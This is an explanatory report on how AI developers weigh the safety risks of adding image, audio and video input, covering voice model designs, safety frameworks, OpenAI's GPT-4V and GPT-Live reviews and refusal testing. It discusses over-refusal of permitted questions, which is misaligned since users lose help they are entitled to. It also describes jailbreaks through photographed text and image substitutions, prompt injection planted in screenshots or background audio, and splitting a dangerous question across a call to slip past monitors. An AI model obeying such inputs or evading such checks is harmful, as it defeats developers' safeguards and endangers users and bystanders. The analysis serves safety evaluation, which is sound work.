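# How AI developers weigh the safety risks of image, audio and video input

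## Input modalities and the risks each one opens

Large language models originally took in and produced only text. Many now also accept photographs, screen captures, speech or video. Each kind of data that a model accepts is an input modality, and a model that accepts several is multimodal. More than 150 million people a week use voice conversation or dictation to talk to ChatGPT, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its current voice models.

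Adding a new modality usually enlarges a system's safety surface, meaning all the ways the system can cause harm or someone can lead it into harm. A text assistant that gains a microphone has to handle tone of voice and other people in the room, and tests on typed messages cover neither. Developers therefore have to reassess the product before they release the new input.

### How pictures and sound enter a language model

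A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software first cuts typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has a stored vector for each token. Pixels and sound waves have no stored vectors, so the developer adds an encoder, a neural network that turns them into vectors of the same kind as those for words. A typical image encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and computes vectors that describe what is in them. A typical sound encoder does the same with very short slices of a recording. These vectors are then combined with those for the user's text in a single sequence. *Gemini*, Google's paper on the first models of that name, describes input in which text alternates with photographs, charts, screenshots, PDF files, video and audio.

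How much detail reaches the model depends on how many vectors the encoder produces. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that hosts Google's downloadable model Gemma 4, lists settings from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image. It recommends the low settings for captions and video and the high ones for documents and small print. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes video as a series of still frames, up to 60 seconds at one frame per second. A 60-second video would take 4,200 tokens at the lowest setting and 67,200 at the highest, which is an obvious reason to use low settings for video. At one frame per second, the model can miss a sign that appears for only half a second. A safety filter that samples the same video at different moments may also check different frames from the ones the model receives.

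A natively multimodal model is a single model trained to process several modalities directly, without first converting them to text. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) uses the phrase for its model, and OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes one neural network that handles text, images and sound together. The older approach is to convert everything to text and pass it to a language model. Voice assistants have used both approaches, and the choice determines how much a text filter (a program that checks writing for forbidden content) can catch.

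### Three designs for voice

The original voice feature in ChatGPT was a cascaded system of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and another read the answer aloud. OpenAI reported an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The language model received only the transcript, which left out tone of voice, background noise and any sign that several people were talking.

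Speech that is transcribed before it reaches the language model is the easiest case for a text filter. Everything the model receives or produces is text, so the filter can check all of it before the user hears the reply. But neither the filter nor the model receives anything the transcript leaves out. A child's request produces the same transcript as an adult's, and "I'm fine" produces the same transcript whether or not the speaker is crying.

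Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT voice feature that OpenAI introduced in 2024, replaced the chain of models with a single model that takes in sound and produces sound, one turn at a time. The delay fell sharply, to an average of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o's responses to audio, according to OpenAI. A text filter now needs a transcript made specially for it. The transcript contains only the words, while the model can also respond to an accent or a second voice in the room. Text filters can miss risks in the model's speech too, since a sentence that looks harmless in writing may be spoken in a seductive tone or in an imitation of a real person. OpenAI built separate safeguards for this model's voice output.

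Turn-taking gives the developer a convenient moment for a check, after the user stops speaking and before the model starts, but the timing is not always reliable. Advanced Voice Mode detects the end of a turn from silence, and OpenAI acknowledges that a short pause or background noise can end the turn too early, so the check covers only part of the sentence.

GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default in July 2026, is a full-duplex voice model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares it to a telephone call and the older design to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, stay quiet, interrupt or call on a tool. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes the task to a stronger model while it keeps the conversation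 going. At launch the stronger model was GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a version for outside developers, in which the stronger model can be GPT-6 Astra or a model from another company.

When the voice model delegates a task, a text filter can check that part of the conversation, because the model doing the task works in text. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) adds that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. A customer who plugs in another company's model therefore presumably depends on that company's safety training. Small talk, consolation and quick answers still come straight from the voice model. A filter can check these too, because GPT-Live-1 supplies a transcript of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. But by the time a sentence is complete enough to judge, the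 user may have heard most of it, so OpenAI runs its checks during the call and can cut a response short.

### Four kinds of added risk

The added safety surface has four parts, which differ in who gets hurt and in what a tester has to look for.

One risk is that users can send an image, recording or video containing a request that the developer already forbids in text. For example, a teenager who knows that the assistant will not write a threatening message to a classmate might write the request on paper and send a photograph of it. The developer's existing rule covers the photograph, but a model that learned to decline the typed request may not decline the photographed one, because photographed words produce different vectors from typed words. An input that someone writes or builds to make a model break its safety rules is called a jailbreak. Testers usually report a refusal rate, the share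 of disallowed requests that the model declines. They also need to watch for over-refusal, where the model declines something that the developer's rules allow, such as a question about a rash because the photograph shows bare skin.

Other risks have no counterpart in text because they come from abilities that a model gains only with image, audio or video input. For example, if someone photographs a stranger on a train and asks for her name, a model may be able to identify her from her face, which it could not do from a typed description of a woman in a grey coat. Models may also be able to work out where a photograph was taken from a skyline and a shop sign, or recognise a speaker from a recording. The person at risk is often outside the conversation and has not consented. Rules written for text give little guidance here, so developers have had to write new ones, including limits on naming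 people in photographs. They also have to deal with ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the photograph or recording cannot support, such as a rating of a job applicant's honesty based on a portrait.

Images and audio can also expose a model to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the model reads. Suppose a user shares a screenshot of a web page and asks for a summary, and the page includes a line in pale grey print instructing AI models to recommend a particular shop. This is hard to rule out because the screenshot arrives as part of the user's own message, so the model has to work out from context that it should report the line rather than obey it. Audio has the same problem, since a full-duplex model takes in sound throughout the call, including the television and the people at the next table. The potential harm is greater when the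 model can act. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, can operate a computer, and a model that works from pictures of a screen could make a purchase because of a planted instruction.

The last risk is the effect on the user. A man who lives alone, for example, might talk to the assistant every evening and gradually stop phoning his sister. No message in those conversations breaks a rule, so neither content filters nor refusal rates would reveal the problem. A pleasant voice that murmurs "mhmm" at the right moments could plausibly strengthen the attachment, though a text chatbot can produce attachment too. OpenAI calls this concern emotional reliance and says it will monitor it over the longer term after launch. It also included the subject in its red teaming before launch, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can find and fix the faults. The topics OpenAI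 lists for GPT-Live include emotional reliance, speaker identification, impersonation, scams and deliberate distortions of the audio.

These parts overlap in practice. For example, a fraudster who plays an assistant a recording of someone's voice and asks it to copy the voice is using a new ability for a purpose that was already forbidden.

### When two harmless inputs combine

Two inputs can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, a user might send a photograph of bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner under a kitchen sink and ask, "Can I mix these?" If the model carelessly says yes and the user mixes them, the kitchen could fill with toxic gas.

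Now suppose the developer checks pictures with one filter and words with another, and allows a message only if it passes both. The words have to pass, because other people send them with a photograph of flour and sugar. The photograph has to pass too, because other people send it to ask which bottle to use on bathroom tiles. Any pair of separate filters that allows those two harmless messages must also allow the dangerous one. Stricter settings don't solve this, because blocking either half would also block the harmless messages that contain it. A multimodal filter or the model itself has to assess the picture and the words together. In this case, the best response is to answer the question with "no" and explain why. Adding speech creates more combinations to assess, since text, images and sound can occur in three different pairs or all together.

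### The tools a developer has

Developers can change the model through training. For GPT-4o, OpenAI describes filtering the data before training and refining the model's behaviour afterwards. Developers can also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

The remaining tools, staged rollout and restricted access, concern release. In a staged rollout, a developer releases a product to more users over time, or one feature at a time, with checks between the steps. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4o with text and image input and planned to offer audio and video input to a small group of trusted partners some weeks later. Restricted access is a lasting limit on who may use an input, where, or for what purpose. For example, parents can decide whether their teenager may use ChatGPT's voice feature, and businesses that want a custom voice for GPT-Live-1 have to request it.

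A common measure helps in comparing these tools. Exposure is the expected amount of harm that people meet through an input:

exposure = number of uses × rate of harmful outcomes per use × severity

If people use a feature 10 million times a week and one use in a million ends badly, there are ten bad outcomes a week. The developer then weights these by severity. Training and filters are meant to lower the rate of bad outcomes, and sometimes their severity. A staged rollout temporarily limits the number of uses, which gives the developer a chance to lower the rate before that number grows. Restricted access limits use by particular people or for particular purposes while it is in place.

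Developers publish much of their reasoning in a system card, a public report on a model's safety tests, known risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating a model's potential for severe harm and setting the safeguards required for release. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place. By July 2026 the framework tracked biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Those categories don't include a model naming a stranger or a user growing attached to its voice, so other tests have to cover these risks.

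### What the leading models accept in late 2026

Most of the information about OpenAI's and Google's models comes from the companies' own listings: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-Live 1*, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, it comes from TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*. For Anthropic's Claude models, it comes from Microsoft's catalogue entry, *claude-fable-5*, and from Roboflow, a computer-vision company.

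| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Text, images | Text | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Text, images | Text | TrustList |
| GPT-Live-1 | OpenAI | Text, audio | Text, audio | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Google | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Google Cloud |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Anthropic | Text, images | Text | Microsoft, Roboflow |

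Of these, only Google's Gemini 4 models take all four kinds of input. But Google still has a separate line of models for live conversation. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has one card for Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, and another for the Gemini 3.8 Audio models, from September.

A product can accept different inputs from the model it runs on. GPT-Live-1 does not accept images, yet a user of ChatGPT's voice feature can upload one, presumably because ChatGPT passes the image to a separate model behind the voice. GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT without video or screen sharing, and in late September The News International's *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT* (2026) still listed both as features of the older Advanced mode on phones. Anyone who wanted to talk about live video from a phone camera was therefore using the older, turn-based model, with the safeguards OpenAI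 had built for it.

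## How developers' own documents justify a launch

Developers give their reasons for releasing a new type of input across several documents. Launch announcements cover the benefits, system cards cover the risks, and safety frameworks set rules for the most serious dangers. Most of the detailed cases come from OpenAI. Companies write these documents about products they want to release, so the admissions in them deserve more weight than the reassurances.

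### The benefits OpenAI cites

The most concrete benefit is for blind people. In March 2023 OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people with impaired sight, began developing a phone feature that used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to describe the user's photographs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the feature until early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

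The pilot also revealed mistakes. One tester complained that the model "very confidently" described a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the feature for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer. OpenAI reports that errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the pilot, but gives no error rate. At 25,000 descriptions a day, the published figures are consistent with 25 serious errors a day (one in every 1,000 descriptions) or one every four days (one in every 100,000).

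OpenAI's main argument for voice is that it makes conversation more natural. It reports that people who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and with Advanced Voice Mode strongly preferred GPT-Live, both overall and for its turn-taking and flow. But in the GPT-4o card, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the model more than they should. It added that a social relationship with an AI might help lonely people but might also harm healthy relationships.

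The number of people who use voice also supports the case for it, although the figure of 150 million a week includes dictation, so it doesn't show how many people converse with the model. OpenAI mentions hands-free help, language practice, bedtime stories and chats during a commute. More use also increases exposure to the risks.

### Why OpenAI held back faces in 2023

Be My Eyes testers wanted descriptions of people, which OpenAI was reluctant to provide. They received them at first, but OpenAI then began blurring the faces in their photographs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and could get a stranger's gender or emotional state wrong. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could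 also correctly recognise someone as a chief executive but give the wrong name.

Google and Microsoft set similar limits. Google's chatbot Bard declined to discuss photographs of people and deleted them, while Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces "for privacy reasons". The added danger from letting chatbots identify people was arguably small. The Decoder notes that specialised services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes were far better at identifying strangers. Google's visual search tool, Lens, also correctly identified Altman. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have given a weaker version of this ability to many more people.

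The testers reasonably countered that a sighted person can learn what other people look like by standing in a public place, and what they themselves look like from a mirror. OpenAI weighed this against the privacy of the people in the photographs, the laws on analysing faces, and the possibility of biased descriptions. By September 2023 it had settled on a compromise and was designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes app describe people's faces without naming them. It hoped to find a way later to let blind users identify people.

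This is the clearest case in the documents of a developer changing a restriction because of a benefit to users. OpenAI based the change on "many impassioned comments" from testers, and published no estimate of how many people would benefit or how many strangers might be harmed. It raised but did not answer the question of whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration when developers decide what a model may infer from a face.

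OpenAI released image input but trained GPT-4V to refuse certain requests about people, including to identify them, state their race or age, or guess at their personality. It described its refusals of ungrounded inferences as "a conservative approach" that it hoped to relax in low-risk cases. For medical images, it relied more on a warning. Medically trained testers found that the model sometimes gave right and wrong answers to the same question about a scan. OpenAI declared GPT-4V unfit for "any medical function", though people could still upload a scan and ask about it.

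### Why OpenAI held back audio in 2024

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it released text and image input first. It wrote that it delayed audio partly because the model's audio "modalities present a variety of novel risks" and partly because it needed time to work on technical infrastructure and usability. OpenAI did not say how much of the delay each reason accounted for, so the length of the delay doesn't show how dangerous it thought audio was.

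OpenAI's August 2024 system card lists several risks that come from the model's speech rather than from audio input. The model might imitate a real person, reproduce copyrighted music, or produce erotic or violent speech that affects people more than the same words in writing. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a program that cuts off any other voice. For the first, limited release of Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing.

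The risks of audio input included identifying a private person from a recording, serving people with some accents less well, and guessing at a speaker's intelligence or religion. For photographs, GPT-4V was supposed to refuse questions about sensitive traits such as race. For audio, OpenAI reasoned that a recording can plausibly reveal an accent but not intelligence, so GPT-4o could answer a question about someone's accent if it hedged, for example by saying that the speaker sounds British.

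When the card came out, OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model behave less safely, and it described its remedies for such problems as "nascent or still in development". It had evidently decided that a limited release could go ahead without finished remedies.

A missing input doesn't always reflect a safety decision. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, and OpenAI said only that it was working to introduce them soon.

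### Whether a new input triggers a new assessment

Safety frameworks cover a much narrower set of harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, so it has little bearing on the problem that led OpenAI to blur faces. For the dangers it does cover, the question is whether adding image, audio or video input obliges OpenAI to assess them again.

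The testing rules in OpenAI's framework do not mention modality. They cover every new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) that the company plans to release. They also cover a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change makes the earlier assessment "no longer reasonably applicable". One of the examples is "significant new features". Live video could easily count as such a feature, but that is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI leaves unclear cases to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still citing it in July 2026.

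Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats modality as one piece of evidence in deciding whether a later version of a model needs a full assessment. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether the model's capabilities have changed materially. These checks "draw on model characteristics, such as its provenance, size, modality", and on its benchmark results. A full assessment follows only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. A new modality therefore does not trigger a full assessment by itself.

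Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no clause on input modalities in its main text. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic gave an existing Claude model audio input without making it much more capable, it would presumably not analyse the change until the next Risk Report.

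*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies, including Meta's framework. The first common element it identifies is capability thresholds, the levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Because these policies are organised around what a model can do, a new type of input matters to the extent that it lets the model do something more dangerous.

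OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Code of Practice for the European Union's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI updates its risk report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk. The examples don't include a change in modality, although a new camera feature might count as an integration. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. This framework sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework and includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

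The wording of these clauses matters most when a company adds an input to a model that is already on the market, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind normally do a full assessment of a new frontier model anyway. Even in a full assessment, the testers may not use the new input. OpenAI's full assessment of GPT-4o, a model built for speech, used mostly written tests.

### The GPT-Live review of July 2026

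GPT-Live is the best-documented example of a framework in practice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviewed the launch. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. External testers took part in the red teaming, but OpenAI made the decision on severe risk internally.

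The group concluded that, "when operating without delegation", neither GPT-Live-1 nor the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini could plausibly be High in any category the framework tracks. OpenAI requires strong safeguards at the High level. In biology and chemistry, a High model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

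OpenAI gives a different argument for each category. It did not run the capability tests for self-improvement, because the GPT-Live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general intelligence. This seems reasonable. A day after the GPT-Live launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed a newer flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below High for self-improvement, so the weaker voice models are very probably below High too.

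For cybersecurity, OpenAI relies on the fact that the voice models can't run code and lack broad access to tools, except through the models to which they delegate. A product update could change that, so OpenAI has committed to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards "before enabling additional tools". In September The News International reported that OpenAI was bringing plugins to live voice in ChatGPT. Plugins presumably count as additional tools if the voice model operates them itself, but not if it hands the work to a stronger model.

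For biology and chemistry, the concern is mainly the stronger model. That model's safeguards apply to work delegated to it, and OpenAI added automated monitors that can interrupt or end a call. OpenAI can also worsen the service for people who repeatedly abuse it, or take action against their accounts. The card includes no biology or cybersecurity scores for the voice models alone, so outsiders have to trust the group's conclusion.

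The product people use delegates to a stronger model, and OpenAI switched delegation on to match real use when it ran the card's tests of everyday harms. But its severe-risk rating covers only the voice model "without delegation". On this reasoning, the system as a whole is safe if the voice model is too weak to be dangerous and the stronger model has adequate safeguards of its own. OpenAI had also promised to keep upgrading the stronger model. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for both biology and cybersecurity, so upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol would put a High-rated model behind the voice model without changing the voice model's rating.

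The voice model and the stronger model could still fail in combination. A caller could spread a dangerous question over ten minutes of friendly conversation, and the voice model might pass on only the last, innocent-looking piece. The stronger model's safeguards would then have little sign of the danger. OpenAI's call monitors might catch the pattern, since they follow the conversation as it unfolds. But OpenAI doesn't report testing the combined system for severe risks, which would be the most direct check on its argument.

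OpenAI also launched GPT-Live-1 with mixed results on everyday harms. The model scored slightly below its predecessor on one test of emotional reliance, a drop that OpenAI describes as statistically insignificant. OpenAI does not say how large a drop would have delayed the release.

### Whether images and sound change severe-risk ratings

OpenAI has sometimes treated a new type of input as irrelevant to the most serious risks. In 2023 it carried over GPT-4's assessment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to GPT-4V. OpenAI justified this in a footnote to GPT-4V's system card, saying that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories".

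The rest of the card gives this argument some support. Testers found that GPT-4V merged neighbouring labels in scientific diagrams, overlooked mathematical symbols, and misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. A model that misreads diagrams so often adds little to what a person could get by typing. But these findings cover one model in 2023, and the argument weakens as models get better at reading images.

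OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and the ability to act autonomously, and Medium for persuasion. It based these ratings on written tests, but also tested persuasion in speech. Some of the other tests would have worked badly in speech, since equations and code are awkward to read aloud. The lack of spoken tests is probably a minor gap for biology, because a spoken question contains much the same information as a typed one.

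Voice might matter more for persuasion, and GPT-4o's red teamers worried that false claims would be more convincing when spoken with emotion. But OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of text as marginally Medium and that of voice as Low. This is weak evidence that speech is less persuasive, because the text study measured opinions on selected political topics, while the voice study measured hypothetical party preferences.

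OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that these risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. GPT-Live therefore launched without a persuasion rating, although it talks far more naturally than GPT-4o did. OpenAI does list manipulation among the risks it manages under European and Californian rules, but it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

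For images, the strongest evidence against the 2023 footnote comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, made the test to measure how well a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Image input suits this task because a person whose experiment has failed may have a photograph of the result but not know how to describe the problem.

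OpenAI uses a set of 350 questions that virologists with doctoral-level expertise wrote and reviewed. Each question presents a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 2⁴ = 16 selections and ten allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a random guess succeeds at most about 6% of the time.

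The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited scored 22.1% on the test on average. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its warning threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. In SecureBio's own runs, the model's best configuration scored 53.5%.

OpenAI uses the result directly in its severe-risk rating. It uses four such tests, alongside red teaming and outside evaluations, to judge whether a model is High in biology. The virology test is the only one of the four that OpenAI describes as multimodal.

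| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 84.1% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated the whole GPT-5.6 family High as a precaution. It suspects that the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols have become too easy to distinguish between the latest models, but it has no such reservation about the virology test, which uses images. An image-based test has therefore become an important part of the evidence for a severe-risk rating, less than three years after OpenAI set images aside.

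This doesn't yet show how much the images contribute. GPT-5.6 Sol's score might come mainly from better knowledge of virology, and OpenAI does not report separate results for questions with and without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's downloadable model Beam, allows a rough estimate. In Reflection's version of the test, 172 of the 279 questions need an image, and Reflection gave Beam only the other 107.

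A model that answered only the 107 text questions correctly would score about 38%. If OpenAI's larger set has a similar mix, at least 17 percentage points of GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.5% came from questions with images. This estimate is rough because the two sets differ and some image questions may be answerable from their text alone. A better experiment would give one model the same questions with the images, without them, and with written descriptions instead. Testing descriptions matters because a skilled user could describe the image to a text-only model, while a novice might not know which details to mention.

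OpenAI's 2023 claim was defensible for GPT-4V, but it doesn't work as a general rule. If a model reads laboratory images well, its developer has to test how image input affects biological risk.

### Competition and the missing numbers

Competition is covered in the safety frameworks through the idea of marginal risk, meaning that a release adds less danger if other companies already offer the same dangerous capability with weak safeguards. OpenAI does not give a rival's product as a reason to launch in its announcements of GPT-4o and GPT-Live.

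Companies differ in how they account for rivals' systems when deciding whether to launch. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High-capability system without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what already exists) plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

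Anthropic argues for considering rivals because a careful company that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. But if every developer compares itself with the least careful one, safeguards across the industry can weaken step by step, even though each release adds little risk. OpenAI's condition that it must keep stronger safeguards than the rival slows this process but does not prevent it. Companies do not always reason this way. In 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft limited what their chatbots could do with faces, even though better face-recognition tools were already available.

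No developer found so far publishes a numerical trade-off between the benefits and harms of a new input. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but its explanations aren't numerical and cover its models in general. Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation" and accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Some subjectivity is unavoidable because there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a blind person's independence against a stranger's privacy. Developers could still publish the rate of harmful outcomes, which would let outsiders estimate exposure to harm.

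OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will break its rules in ChatGPT. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who had allowed this use of their data, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated grader then checked the replies for violations. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the rule on harassment. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

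The forecast also showed violations involving sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar", but did not say what level of violations that bar allowed. It also left multimodal conversations out of the simulation, so it had no forecast for conversations that included photographs. For GPT-Live, OpenAI published scores on deliberately difficult spoken prompts and cautioned that the scores do not reflect how often the models fail in ordinary use.

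## Pre-release tests of image and video input

Before releasing image input, a developer can test whether the model refuses forbidden requests that involve images and whether it interprets images correctly. OpenAI did both for GPT-4V in 2023. Its system card is still useful because it explains how OpenAI built the tests and gives refusal rates. Google's recent cards give only the change in results from one model to the next, and xAI's April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 has no separate safety results for images.

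### How OpenAI tested GPT-4V

OpenAI measured accuracy as well as refusal rates. Its accuracy tests gave the model five answers to choose from, so random guessing would score about 20%. Both measures are useful because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do.

OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people in photos. It used public photo collections of celebrities and members of Congress, and photos of employees to represent people who are not public figures. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy was 0%. That score reflects refusals rather than an inability to recognise faces. The ability probably remained in the model, and a successful jailbreak might have let someone use it.

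OpenAI checked whether the model guessed people's race, gender and age less accurately for some groups than for others. Accuracy was similar across groups, but OpenAI trained the model to decline most requests for these guesses. It reasoned that even equally accurate guesses can harm some groups more than others, depending on how people use them.

OpenAI also measured how accurately GPT-4V could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and identify where a photograph was taken. These abilities are useful, but they could also help someone get past a security check or find a person who is hiding. In most cases, GPT-4V could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city.

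### Forbidden requests rebuilt as pictures

OpenAI checked whether people could use pictures to get around its existing rules. It took written tests it had used for GPT-4 and replaced up to two words in each with images, which it called "image synonyms". For example, a picture of a knife could replace the word "kill". The request keeps the same meaning, so if the model refuses the written version but answers the one with pictures, the pictures are probably the cause.

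OpenAI used the same method to make training examples. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful short phrases in a written request, and OpenAI replaced each with an image from the web. People then reviewed the results and discarded the poor ones. OpenAI also varied the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to make the refusals more robust.

After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences, such as which of two people in a photograph is more dangerous. The training examples for ungrounded inferences came from OpenAI's red teaming.

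A user can also put forbidden words in an image. OpenAI converted a large set of known written jailbreaks into screenshots, which a program that searches typed messages would miss. One safeguard ran uploaded images through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into ordinary text, then scored that text for harmful content. In tests on screenshots of written requests the model should refuse, the model and the added safeguards together refused 100%, meeting the company's internal target.

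OCR only helps with words the software can read, so a forbidden request in handwriting or distorted letters can get past the filter if the model reads them better than the software does. OCR also can't detect a harmful meaning in a picture of a knife. For sexually explicit uploads, OpenAI used a different check, modelled on the one for its image generator DALL·E. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's safety documents, now includes a separate card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

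### Why a high refusal rate says little about new requests

OpenAI didn't state how many prompts it used to test GPT-4V, but the percentages suggest that there may have been very few. The model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, which matches 35 out of 36. OpenAI also measured how often the model refused in the right style, meaning briefly. This rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice, which matches 16 and 26 out of 36, and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences, which matches 3 and 20 out of 40. Larger sets could produce the same percentages, so this is a guess, but it would be quite a coincidence for all three illicit-advice figures to fit 36.

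If the sets were that small, luck could have affected the results a lot. With the usual 95% confidence interval, one failure in 36 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14.5%, and a perfect score on 40 prompts with a rate of up to about 9%.

More prompts would narrow these ranges, but only for requests similar to the ones in the set. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V on requests in which pictures replaced harmful phrases, and its tests used the same kind of substitution. A user might instead draw a comic strip, or upload a photograph of a half-finished device and ask what comes next. OpenAI refined its tests after looking at real requests from a developer trial, which should have made them more realistic, but people who want to get around a rule will look for requests that the AI company hasn't thought of.

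xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the test, although its figures aren't specific to images. xAI first used a set of several thousand forbidden requests, which it had already used for Grok 4. Grok 4.20 complied with about 0% of them, and adding standard jailbreak wording raised this to 2% at most. But when xAI used a different test, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks as an agent, Grok complied 30% of the time without any jailbreak. In another test, an automated tool built detailed scenarios to put pressure on the model, and Grok cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios.

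These results show that a model can do almost perfectly on a fixed list of single messages and still fail often in other situations. The tests differ in difficulty, and probably in how strictly they count a violation, so the gap between 0% and 30% doesn't measure any single weakness. Reusing the list makes such a gap more likely, because a developer can gradually improve its models on the requests it knows about. Google guards against this in some of its tests by hiding the prompts from the team that builds the model.

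A high refusal rate can also hide over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would score 100% on all of OpenAI's refusal tests. The GPT-4V card gives no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless questions about people the model also refused when it scored 98%. Over-refusal could, for example, prevent a blind user from finding out whether her son is smiling in a photograph.

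### What outside experts found

OpenAI also asked outside experts to look for problems by hand. They found some that a refusal rate would not show, including wrong answers to permitted questions and failures to recognise harmful material.

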